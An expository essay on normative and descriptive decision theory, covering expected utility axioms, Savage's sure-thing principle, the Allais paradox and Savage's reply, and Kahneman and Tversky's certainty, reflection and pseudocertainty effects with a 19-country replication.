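# Normative and Descriptive Decision Theory and the Certainty Effect in Human Choice

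## How an agent should choose and how people do choose

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose between options when they cannot be sure what each option will bring. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and statisticians all work on the subject. Some study what an ideally rational agent would choose, others study what people actually choose and why, and a smaller group wants to help people choose better.

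A shopper who has just bought a $600 washing machine is offered five years of free repairs for another $90. The normative question is whether she should pay, given the odds of a breakdown and what the money means to her. The descriptive question is whether shoppers in her position do pay. If many of them choose badly by their own standards, a prescriptive question is whether printing the breakdown rate on the price tag would help. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, treated prescriptive questions separately because advice has to suit people who, unlike the idealised agent of normative theory, have anxieties, regrets and a limited attention span.

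Different evidence bears on each question. A descriptive model should fit the choices people make, so an experiment or a sales record can refute it. A normative model should be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and people test it mostly by argument, working out what its principles imply and considering whether a thoughtful person could accept the implications. A prescriptive method should help the people who use it decide better. That is hard to establish, and Bell and colleagues admitted that they could cite no trial in which people trained in their favoured method had outperformed a control group.

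An experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues describe, bears on all three questions. Patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 people who had treatment A, 90 survived the treatment and 38 were alive five years later; of 100 who had treatment B, all survived the treatment and 26 were alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as survival rates, 37% of respondents chose B. When they gave the same figures as death rates, 61% did. Both groups had the same information, so under the usual normative theory the wording should not have affected their choices. A descriptive theory has to explain why it did, and a doctor still has to decide how to word the figures for patients.

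### Lotteries and utility

Decision theorists call an option a lottery if it comes with stated outcomes and stated probabilities. A roulette bet is a lottery, and so is a sure $30, which is simply a lottery with one outcome. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent. To get the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

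EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a woman's utility from winning x dollars is the square root of x, and she is offered a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The toss pays $50 on average, but its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so she is indifferent between the two. If she can have a sure $30 instead, with a utility of about 5.48, she takes it and gives up $20 of average winnings to avoid the risk.

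Economists call this risk aversion, and in this framework it comes entirely from the curve of the utility function. Her first $25 adds five units of utility, and the next $75 adds only five more. She is still maximising expected utility. If the curve bent the other way, she would seek risk. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used a curve with both bends to explain why some people insure their houses and also visit casinos.

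A utility curve can plausibly explain only so much ordinary caution. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* reviews a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who turn down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100. An expected utility maximiser who turns this bet down at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, no matter how large, because the curve has to flatten so fast. Hardly anyone is that cautious. But refusing the small bet does not by itself break any rule of rational choice, and some curve, however odd, will always fit the refusal.

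### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

So far we have taken the utilities as given. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from preferences alone. In the table, A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries.

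| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | For all A, B: A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Her preferences do not run in circles. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p in [0, 1] with pA + (1 − p)C ~ B |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. | For all C and all p in (0, 1]: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |

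By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, but once they are set, her choices determine all its other values. The woman above was indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so if nothing has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, her utility for $25 is 0.5.

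Transitivity has the simplest defence. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap around the circle, and ends up with what she started with, minus the money. Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death, because many people think no one would accept any chance of dying to gain $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

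Mixtures also depend on the assumption that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. For example, a chance to win a prize if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row must be as good as a chance to win it if one particular ball is drawn from an urn of eight. Someone who enjoys or dreads the suspense of the tosses might disagree.

The independence axiom makes preferences linear in probability. Suppose two lotteries share a probability q of the same outcome C, and with the remaining probability p one gives A and the other gives B. Their expected utilities are pu(A) + qu(C) and pu(B) + qu(C). The shared term qu(C) cancels when they are compared, so C cannot affect the choice. Linearity also means that a percentage point of probability has the same value at any starting probability. If the alternative to a prize is nothing, raising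 the chance of the prize from 99% to 100% adds exactly as much expected utility as raising it from 10% to 11%.

A picture that economists often use makes the point geometrically. Fix three prizes, say $0, $30 and $100, and plot each lottery by its chance of the worst prize (horizontally) and its chance of the best (vertically). Curves join lotteries that the agent likes equally. For an expected utility maximiser, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains, these curves are straight and parallel, and a steeper slope means more risk aversion. The slope is

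(u($30) − u($0)) / (u($100) − u($30)),

and no probabilities appear in it. For the woman with the square-root utility it comes to about 1.21. She will accept one more percentage point of risk of ending up with nothing only if she gets at least 1.21 more points of chance at $100, with the chance of $30 shrinking to make room. This is her price for risk whether she starts from a sure $30 or from a long shot.

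### Savage's sure-thing principle

The probabilities are known at a roulette table, but not in most choices. Nobody can tell someone betting on a football match the probability that the striker will get hurt, for example. Savage, a statistician, built a theory for such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world without specifying any probabilities. He proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms can be represented as having definite degrees of belief and using them to maximise expected utility.

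One of these axioms is the sure-thing principle. Savage, in *The sure-thing principle*, a passage from the 1954 book, leads up to it with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican were going to win. He finds that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat were going to win. So he should buy, without waiting for the result. The general principle concerns four acts and an event E:

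| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Acts f and g have the same outcome, Z, if event E does not happen, so only their outcomes under E should matter to the choice between them. Replacing Z with W in both acts gives f′ and g′ and changes nothing relevant, so f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′.

The sure-thing principle is close to independence, and many writers treat the two as one idea. But independence requires the agent to ignore a shared portion of probability, whereas the sure-thing principle requires her to ignore states in which her options have the same outcome. Deriving independence from Savage's principle also requires her to be indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, however those outcomes line up with the states. Savage's other axioms help to supply this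 condition. Someone prone to regret may not be indifferent between such acts, because she cares what the rejected option would have given her in the state that came about. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 to describe such people, is compatible with the sure-thing principle but not with independence.

### Risk aversion and the certainty effect

The certainty effect is the tendency to favour a sure outcome more strongly than an expected utility maximiser who made the same choices among uncertain outcomes could. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), which also proposed the descriptive theory of that name, described the effect as underweighting merely probable outcomes relative to certain ones.

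No single choice can reveal it. A man who takes a sure $30 over an even chance of $100 may just have a curved utility function, like the woman above. Now divide both chances of winning by five, so that he chooses between a 20% chance of $30 and a 10% chance of $100, and suppose that this time he goes for the $100. Set the utility of nothing at zero, which is harmless because the zero point is free. His first choice implies

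u($30) > 0.5 × u($100).

His second implies 0.1 × u($100) > 0.2 × u($30), which is to say

u($30) < 0.5 × u($100).

No utility function, whether curved, straight or kinked, is consistent with both choices. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with each lottery mixed, in the proportion one to four, with one that pays nothing, so he has violated the independence axiom. In the picture, he faces the same trade in both choices: one more percentage point of chance at $100 for each extra percentage point of risk of getting nothing. He refuses the trade when he would have to give up a sure gain, but accepts it when neither option is certain.

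Risk aversion is therefore compatible with expected utility theory, but the certainty effect is not, because no amount of curvature in the utility function can account for it. Rabin's result challenges only the claim that curvature explains everyday caution about small sums. Maurice Allais designed his 1952 questions to reveal this kind of conflict between the theory and people's choices.

### A standard and a hypothesis

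Economists have used expected utility theory to explain, predict and recommend choices. Stefánsson attributes this partly to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Economists have traditionally distrusted claims about people's attitudes that they could not restate as claims about choice. Claims about utility seemed especially suspect until the theorem showed how to restate them. To say that someone maximises expected utility is to say that her preferences between lotteries satisfy the theorem's axioms, which anyone can test by offering her lotteries. The axioms could therefore serve as both a proposed standard of rationality and a testable hypothesis about how people choose.

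Expecting the hypothesis to be true requires a further argument. The economist Chris Starmer finds one in a 1952 paper by Friedman and Savage, though he does not accept it. It holds that genuine principles of rationality would be evident to most people, who would then act on them. Another argument relies on markets. Bell and colleagues describe economists who know that most individuals violate the axioms, but who expect a few sharp traders to profit from the violations until everyone learns. This may be reasonable for prices, but it gives little reason to expect consistency from a person answering two questions about hypothetical lotteries, where nobody is on the other side of the bet.

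The two readings can also differ for a single axiom, such as completeness. Itzhak Gilboa has argued that completeness is nearly true by definition as a description, because whatever a person chooses counts as what she prefers; it is also compelling as a norm, because some choice has to be made. Robert Aumann thought it was inaccurate about real life and hard to accept even as an ideal, because rationality surely does not require anyone to rank lotteries she will never face.

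"Utility" also means different things in prediction and advice. To predict choices, a theory only needs people to choose as if they were maximising something. Recommending an option because it has the highest expected utility assumes that the person's utilities exist before the choice. Bell and colleagues doubted this. They called the idea that utilities exist deep down a "Platonic myth" and thought an adviser has to build them with the client, bit by bit.

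If most people violate independence, it fails as a description of behaviour. Whether it also fails as a standard for rational choice is a separate question. Allais thought the choices of sensible people were evidence about the standard. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went much further, arguing that norms of reasoning rest on people's own untutored judgements, so no experiment could show people in general to be irrational. According to Stefánsson, most economists now think that expected utility may need replacing as a description of choice but still stands as a norm. Philosophers are more inclined than economists to defend the people who violate it.

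## Allais's two questions and Savage's change of mind

In May 1952 the CNRS, France's national research organisation, held a six-day symposium in Paris on risk in economics. Savage presented the axioms he would publish two years later, and the American economist Paul Samuelson defended the independence axiom. Most of the other Americans took their side, as did the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Their main opponents were three Frenchmen trained as engineers: Pierre Massé, Georges Morlat and Maurice Allais. During a lunch break Allais gave Savage some hypothetical choices between gambles, and Savage's answers contradicted his own theory.

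Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, found no mention of these choices in the symposium's proceedings, although many accounts say that Allais presented them there. They first appeared in a memoir that Allais worked on that summer. The editor printed it in the same 1953 volume as the proceedings, which explains the confusion, and Allais published a shorter version in the journal *Econometrica* that year. He also claimed at times that everyone he tested in Paris had fallen into the trap. Jallais, Pradier and Teira, in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, checked his later writings and found no examples besides Savage, de Finetti, Edmond Malinvaud and George Shackle, who already rejected expected utility.

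### The two choices

Allais used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, but most people now learn a version with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

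Many people take Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. They would rather have a fortune for certain than accept even a small risk of missing it for a chance at a bigger one. In the second choice they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance of winning is so close to an 11% chance that they choose the larger prize.

No utility function fits this pair of answers. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

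u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides:

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

This reverses the inequality from the first choice. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, an expected utility maximiser takes Gambles 1 and 3 if they value $1 million at more than ten elevenths of $5 million, and Gambles 2 and 4 if they value it at less. Both pairs of choices are consistent with the theory, which doesn't favour either.

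The term that drops out in each choice is an 89% chance of an outcome that both gambles share. That outcome is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Decision theorists call this a common consequence problem, where "consequence" means outcome. Apart from the shared 89%, both choices offer the same trade. The person can give up an 11% chance of $1 million to get a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

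Rewriting the gambles in terms of a smaller lottery traces the contradiction to the independence axiom. Let L be a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Gamble 2 is then an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of $1 million, and Gamble 4 is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing. Replacing L with a sure $1 million turns them into Gambles 1 and 3. By independence, anyone who prefers the sure $1 million to L should choose Gambles 1 and 3, and anyone who prefers L should choose Gambles 2 and 4.

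This step treats a lottery over lotteries as a simple lottery. Mongin points out that people who give the usual answers could in principle be rejecting that assumption and not independence. Most decision theorists still conclude that people are rejecting independence, partly because that makes it easier to build rival theories.

### A dispute about rational people

Almost nobody at the symposium defended expected utility theory as a description of human behaviour, although most decision theorists since Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper have treated the paradox as evidence that it fails as one. The economist Jacob Marschak said early on that the theory could stand unchanged only as a norm. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining how real men behave. Only Milton Friedman made a sustained case for it as an empirical generalisation, and he got little response. Allais readily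 agreed with Samuelson that the only problem was whether a rational man should follow the theory. If he had shown only that real people depart from it, he would have told his opponents something they had already conceded.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes read Allais this way at the time. In *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des Postulats et Axiomes de l'École Américaine* (1959), he wrote that Allais's central thesis was that a rational man need not maximise expected utility.

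Savage changed his view of what the theory was for, but he seems to have done so mostly without Allais's help. This contradicts another common story, in which the Americans thought the theory was a true description until Allais proved them wrong, and only then began to call it a norm. Jallais and colleagues tell a version of this story about Savage. He did use the theory descriptively when he and Friedman wrote about insurance and gambling in 1948. But his symposium paper, which Mongin quotes, offers the axioms as principles that nobody would want to break deliberately and claims only that behaviour sometimes agrees with them.

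### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972), was frank about his answers. He had chosen Gambles 1 and 4 immediately, and he still felt drawn to them when he wrote the book. He had since found another way to look at the problem. Suppose that someone runs the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn. Savage's prizes were $500,000 and $2.5 million:

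| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In the last column, which covers tickets 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same amount, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. In the other columns, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2. Savage concluded that both choices depended on whether he would sell an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2.5 million. He preferred the gift, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that in switching he had "corrected an error."

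Savage could see from the table that his two answers should match, but not which one to change. Someone more willing to take risks could have accepted the same argument and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage claimed objectivity only for reducing the two choices to one question, and he treated the answer as purely personal.

Savage admitted that it is odd to call a preference an error, since preferences are subjective, but he gave an example of what he meant. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 to put a radio in it. The price of the car had made the price of the radio hard to judge, much as the difference between a 10% and an 11% chance of winning looks negligible when both gambles will probably pay nothing.

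Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how Allais's two choices may have looked to Savage at first. He may have seen one as a choice between a certain large prize and a gamble with a very unlikely bad result, and the other as a choice between two unlikely prizes of different sizes. On their account, he then reached consistent preferences by real reasoning, without having to assume that rationality required them. But his initial preferences were mistaken by his own standards. They deny that his example entitles economists to find and correct the same error in other people's choices.

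The car buyer gets the same radio for the same money whichever way he thinks about it, but Allais did not accept that the 11 tickets offer the same thing in both of his choices.

### Allais's case for the pattern

According to Mongin's reconstruction of Allais's *Econometrica* article, Allais argued that the theory's axioms could not settle what a rational man should do, because one can also ask whether a rational man should obey the axioms. He started instead from a definition of rationality that he thought was hard to reject. By this definition, a rational person ranks her options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a lottery to one that stochastically dominates it. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every payoff level and more likely to reach some. Expected utility does not follow from these conditions,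 and choosing Gambles 1 and 4 violates none of them.

His opponents could reply that the definition was too thin and had left independence out. Allais therefore added what he called the "experimental definition of rationality", which meant observing the choices of people whom we have other reasons to consider rational. Jallais and colleagues note that he had in mind people of high scientific achievement who knew probability theory well. He thought that if such people took Gambles 1 and 4, his opponents had to show what was irrational about it. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had used the same method in the 1730s, when he recommended maximising expected utility and argued that experienced merchants and insurers were already doing something like it.

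It is hard to decide whose choices count. A good education does not guarantee good judgement about risk, and a successful merchant may just have been lucky. Allais's evidence was also thin. Later in 1952 he sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter one to members of his Paris seminar, but he did not publish results until 1979. According to Mongin, 46% of the answers to the two choices violated expected utility. That may be enough to show that some apparently rational people choose this way. But by the same test, slightly more than half of the respondents Allais selected gave answers consistent with Savage's theory.

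Allais also gave reasons for the choices. A very prudent person takes Gamble 1 because it guarantees a considerable sum and Gamble 2 does not. Neither Gamble 3 nor Gamble 4 guarantees anything, so she can sensibly choose the one with the higher average payoff. On this view, the last percentage point of probability before certainty is worth more to her than a point in the middle of the scale, and she will accept a lower average payoff to get it.

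More generally, Allais thought that the value of a chance depends on the other chances it comes with. In Gamble 1, the 11 chances in 100 of winning $1 million complete a certainty, and in Gamble 3 they are the only chances of winning anything. Morlat had already offered the symposium an example where this idea applies and prudence about a sure gain does not:

| | Guillotined | Wins 1,000 francs | Wins 2,000 francs | Wins 1,000,000 francs |
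|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| First choice, riskier | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second choice, safer | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| Second choice, riskier | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat reported that many apparently reasonable people took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, where the two risks of death seemed much the same. The only difference between the choices is that the second moves 48 percentage points of probability from a small win to death in both options. So this is also a common consequence problem, but none of its options has a certain outcome.

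These examples reflected Allais's objection to judging risky choices by averages alone. He believed that each outcome has a psychological value for a person, independent of risk. Expected utility, as he understood it, averages these values and ignores how widely they are spread. He did not think it irrational for a cautious person to accept a lower average in return for less spread. Marschak argued that maximising expected utility brings good results in the long run, but Allais answered that most risky decisions are isolated events, for which there is no long run.

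Mongin thinks these reasons support only the conclusion that a rational person may depart from expected utility. Consistency neither requires nor rules out a liking for certainty, and the same is true of a curved utility function. Allais was tempted by the stronger claim that obeying the theory would sometimes be irrational. Mongin argues that this claim would require a person to hold, on reflection, a general rule of conduct that permits only Gambles 1 and 4.

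### Can tickets be valued one at a time?

The stated probabilities do not determine which tickets win, so Savage had to choose an arrangement. In 1972 Ole Hagen pointed out that Savage's argument fails under a different one. Gambles 1, 2 and 3 stay the same, but Gamble 4 pays its $2.5 million on tickets 91 to 100, which still gives it a 10% chance of winning. Gamble 3 now wins on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 on ten different tickets, so removing the shared outcomes cannot turn the second choice into the first.

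Savage can repair this by adding the condition that links his principle to independence. Under that condition, the two versions of Gamble 4 are equally good because their probabilities are the same. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this the reduction principle and suggests that the debate could depend on it and on transitivity. Allais took up Hagen's objection in 1979, but it does not help him much. His theory evaluates a lottery by the probability distribution of its psychological values, so he had no reason to care which tickets won.

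Allais's real disagreement with Savage was over whether the prizes on tickets 1 to 11 can be valued without considering the other 89. The argument that they can is that only one ticket will be drawn. If it is number 50, the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 makes no difference, and if it is number 7, nobody receives the prize on number 50. Samuelson had defended the independence axiom with the same reasoning at the symposium. Allais replied that this means valuing the gamble after part of the uncertainty has been resolved, whereas people have to choose beforehand, when all the chances are still combined. He argued that security is a feature of the whole set of tickets rather than of any single ticket.

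Security sometimes has effects that anyone would count as part of the outcome. A woman who holds Gamble 1 can promise her family a house before the draw, but with Gamble 2 she might have to break that promise. The $500,000 in Gamble 1 therefore comes with the benefit of being able to plan on it, and the table lists two different outcomes as the same sum. If they are listed separately, her choices may fit expected utility. The same is true of someone who would feel worse about winning nothing after turning down a sure fortune.

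Savage allowed redescriptions of this kind. A pilot who risks his life in a stunt seems to gain nothing by it until we learn that he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage. Savage also warned that a theorist who redescribes choices too freely makes the theory true by definition.

The hard case is an immediate draw in which the security changes nobody's plans or feelings. A person who still wants Gambles 1 and 4 must care about the spread of possible outcomes for its own sake, a view that the philosopher Lara Buchak has since developed into a theory. Savage's table makes this person's position look strange, because they value the same prizes on the same 11 tickets differently depending on what they would have won if another ticket had been drawn. But the table does not refute the position, because the argument relies on valuing tickets separately, which this person rejects. Savage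 did not think deduction could settle the matter either. He wrote that anyone who kept such a pair of preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing principle. In the 1960s, researchers began to test how many people would keep them.

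## Kahneman and Tversky's sure 3,000 against a likely 4,000

Allais asked about sums that hardly anyone will ever own. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published answers to questions about much smaller sums. Students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States chose between hypothetical lotteries in printed booklets. Between 64 and 141 people answered each question. The amounts in Israel were in Israeli pounds, and a typical household there took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

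Four of the questions used only the sums 3,000 and 4,000:

| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3,000 for certain | 80% chance to win 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% chance to win 3,000 | 20% chance to win 4,000 | 35% | 65% |
| Lose 3,000 for certain | 80% chance to lose 4,000 | 8% | 92% |
| 25% chance to lose 3,000 | 20% chance to lose 4,000 | 58% | 42% |

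The two questions about winning form a common ratio problem. Dividing both chances in the top row by four gives the chances in the row below, so in both questions the riskier option is four fifths as likely to pay as the safer one. Most people took the sure 3,000, although the gamble pays 3,200 on average. When both chances were divided by four, most people chose the chance at 4,000.

No utility function fits both majority choices, as with the man who took a sure $30 and then a 10% chance of $100. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000). The second implies 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. An expected utility maximiser can prefer the option paying 3,000 or the one paying 4,000, but must prefer the same prize in both problems. Kahneman and Tversky reported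 that more than half of their respondents switched.

Kahneman and Tversky also tested a version of Allais's problem with smaller prizes. In it, 82% of people chose a certain 2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The two prizes differed by only 100, so the effect requires neither great wealth nor a huge jackpot.

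### The mirror pattern for losses

The questions about losses test Allais's appeal to security. A person who values security should accept a certain loss of 3,000 rather than a gamble that loses either 4,000 or nothing, because the gamble is uncertain and loses more on average. But 92% of respondents chose the gamble. When both probabilities of loss were cut to a quarter of their original values, a small majority preferred the smaller loss, though the margin was narrow enough to be due to chance.

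Certainty made gains more attractive and losses less attractive. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that a general liking for certainty, or a dislike of variable outcomes, could not explain the choices for both gains and losses. They called the reversal of preferences between gains and losses the reflection effect.

### The replication in 19 countries

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They ran the survey online in the summer of 2019. They scaled the amounts so that 3,000 again stood for roughly a month's household income, so Americans chose between a sure $6,000 and an 80% chance of $8,000. The money was still hypothetical. The participants had a median age of 29, and two thirds had a university education.

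The certainty effect appeared in every country. People were more likely to take the safer gain when it was certain than when the chances of both gains were cut to a quarter, and this difference did not vary significantly in size between countries. The matching effect for losses also appeared in all of them.

However, one of the majorities disappeared. Across all countries, 51% chose the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The result still contradicts expected utility theory, because people with fixed utilities would answer both questions the same way and the two percentages would match. But it is less dramatic than in 1979, and some economists attribute the whole effect to random errors, which pull the answers to a close question towards an even split. The reflection effect replicated least well, appearing in only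 16% of the countries for the pair of questions with the reduced chances, since people who are evenly divided about gains have no clear preference to reverse.

The researchers compared each person's answers on 13 pairs of questions. The most common number of pairs on which a person violated expected utility theory in the predicted direction was five. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory could accommodate 91% of the pairs of answers, against about 44% for expected utility. Prospect theory had a slight advantage in this comparison because it permits every pair of answers that expected utility permits, plus violations in one direction. Still, about 47% of the pairs were violations in that direction, and only 9% were in the other.

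The certainty effect can occur even when people are experienced and no probabilities are stated. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other depended on the difference between the index's closing values today and tomorrow. It paid $25,000 if the difference was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was larger. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68% of the managers. When both options were changed to pay nothing below 30 points, 77% chose the one that could pay $75,000. Of the managers, 53% made both choices.

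People's choices between these bets directly violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Hagen had complained that Savage's table worked only because Savage had assigned the winning tickets conveniently. In the Dow Jones bets, the shared outcome falls in the same states of the world for both options, and the outcomes can't be rearranged.

### Values and decision weights

In prospect theory, people first simplify the options, a stage Kahneman and Tversky called editing, and then evaluate what is left. This evaluation resembles expected utility with two changes.

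The first change is that outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, rather than as levels of total wealth. The value function v flattens in both directions, so the difference between gaining 100 and 200 feels larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and 1,200, and the same goes for losses. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains. Someone can therefore refuse an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 because they would mind the loss more than they would enjoy the gain, without having the implausibly curved utility function in Rabin's argument.

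Decision weights are the other change. Instead of multiplying each value by its probability p, a person multiplies it by w(p), where w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. In between, w exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version used this formula for gains:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability and the theory behaves like expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 and the value of a gain of x as x^0.88. They based these estimates on a separate experiment in which people compared gambles with sure amounts.

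The values of the two prizes are 3,000^0.88 ≈ 1,148 and 4,000^0.88 ≈ 1,478. The rest is multiplication:

| Option | Decision weight | Value of the prize | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1.00 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.61 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.29 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.26 | 1,478 | 386 |

The sure 3,000 wins easily, and then the 20% chance of 4,000 wins, as in 1979.

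The decision weights account for the whole pattern. By the value function, 3,000 is worth about 78% as much as 4,000. In both choices, the chance of winning 4,000 is 80% of the chance of winning 3,000, so a person who weighted probabilities at face value would take the riskier option both times. But going from certainty to an 80% chance reduces the decision weight by 39%, whereas going from a 25% chance to a 20% chance reduces it by only about 10%. For losses, applying the same weights to negative values reverses the preferences. The value function is steeper for losses, but this multiplies both sides of each comparison equally and doesn't affect the choices.

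Parameters from one experiment reproduce the majority choices in another, which is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass. Any weighting function passes if it gives an 80% chance less than 0.78 of full weight and a 20% chance more than 0.78 of the weight of a 25% chance. Other theories can also explain both choices. In regret theory, for example, people take the sure 3,000 because they expect to regret gambling and losing.

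### Why the 1992 version ranks outcomes

The 1979 theory gave each outcome its own weight, which can make a worse lottery look better. For example, a 10% chance of $100 stochastically dominates a lottery with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, so nobody should want the second lottery. But w(0.10) is about 0.19 and w(0.05) is about 0.13, so the two 5% chances have a combined weight of about 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the single 10% chance.

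Kahneman and Tversky originally answered that people notice such cases during editing and discard the dominated option. In 1992 they adopted an idea that the economist John Quiggin had proposed ten years earlier. It ranks the outcomes and gives each gain the weight of getting at least that much minus the weight of getting more. The $100 prize then gets w(0.05), or 0.13, and the $99 prize gets w(0.10) − w(0.05), or about 0.05. The total weight is 0.19 again, and the dominated lottery has the lower value.

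None of this changes the calculation for 3,000 and 4,000, because each option has only one prize and the two versions give the same result for such lotteries.

### Certain only after a first draw

Kahneman and Tversky asked another 141 people about a game in two stages. There is a 75% chance that the game ends at the first stage with no prize. Players who reach the second stage get either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and they have to choose between these options before the game starts.

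A player who chooses the 3,000 has a 25% chance of getting it, because that is the chance of reaching the second stage. A player who chooses the gamble has a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% chance of getting 4,000. When people were offered these same chances in the earlier problem, 65% chose the 4,000, but in the two-stage game 78% chose the 3,000.

Two years later Tversky and Kahneman compared all three forms of such a problem, with $30 and $45 as the prizes and a different group of people for each form:

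| Form of the question | Chose $30 | Chose $45 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 | 78% | 22% |
| The same choice, after a first stage that 25% of players survive | 74% | 26% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 42% | 58% |

The people in the middle row had the same chances of winning as those in the bottom row, but they answered almost exactly like those in the top row. Tversky and Kahneman called this the pseudocertainty effect, because people treat the $30 as certain when it is certain only for players who reach the second stage.

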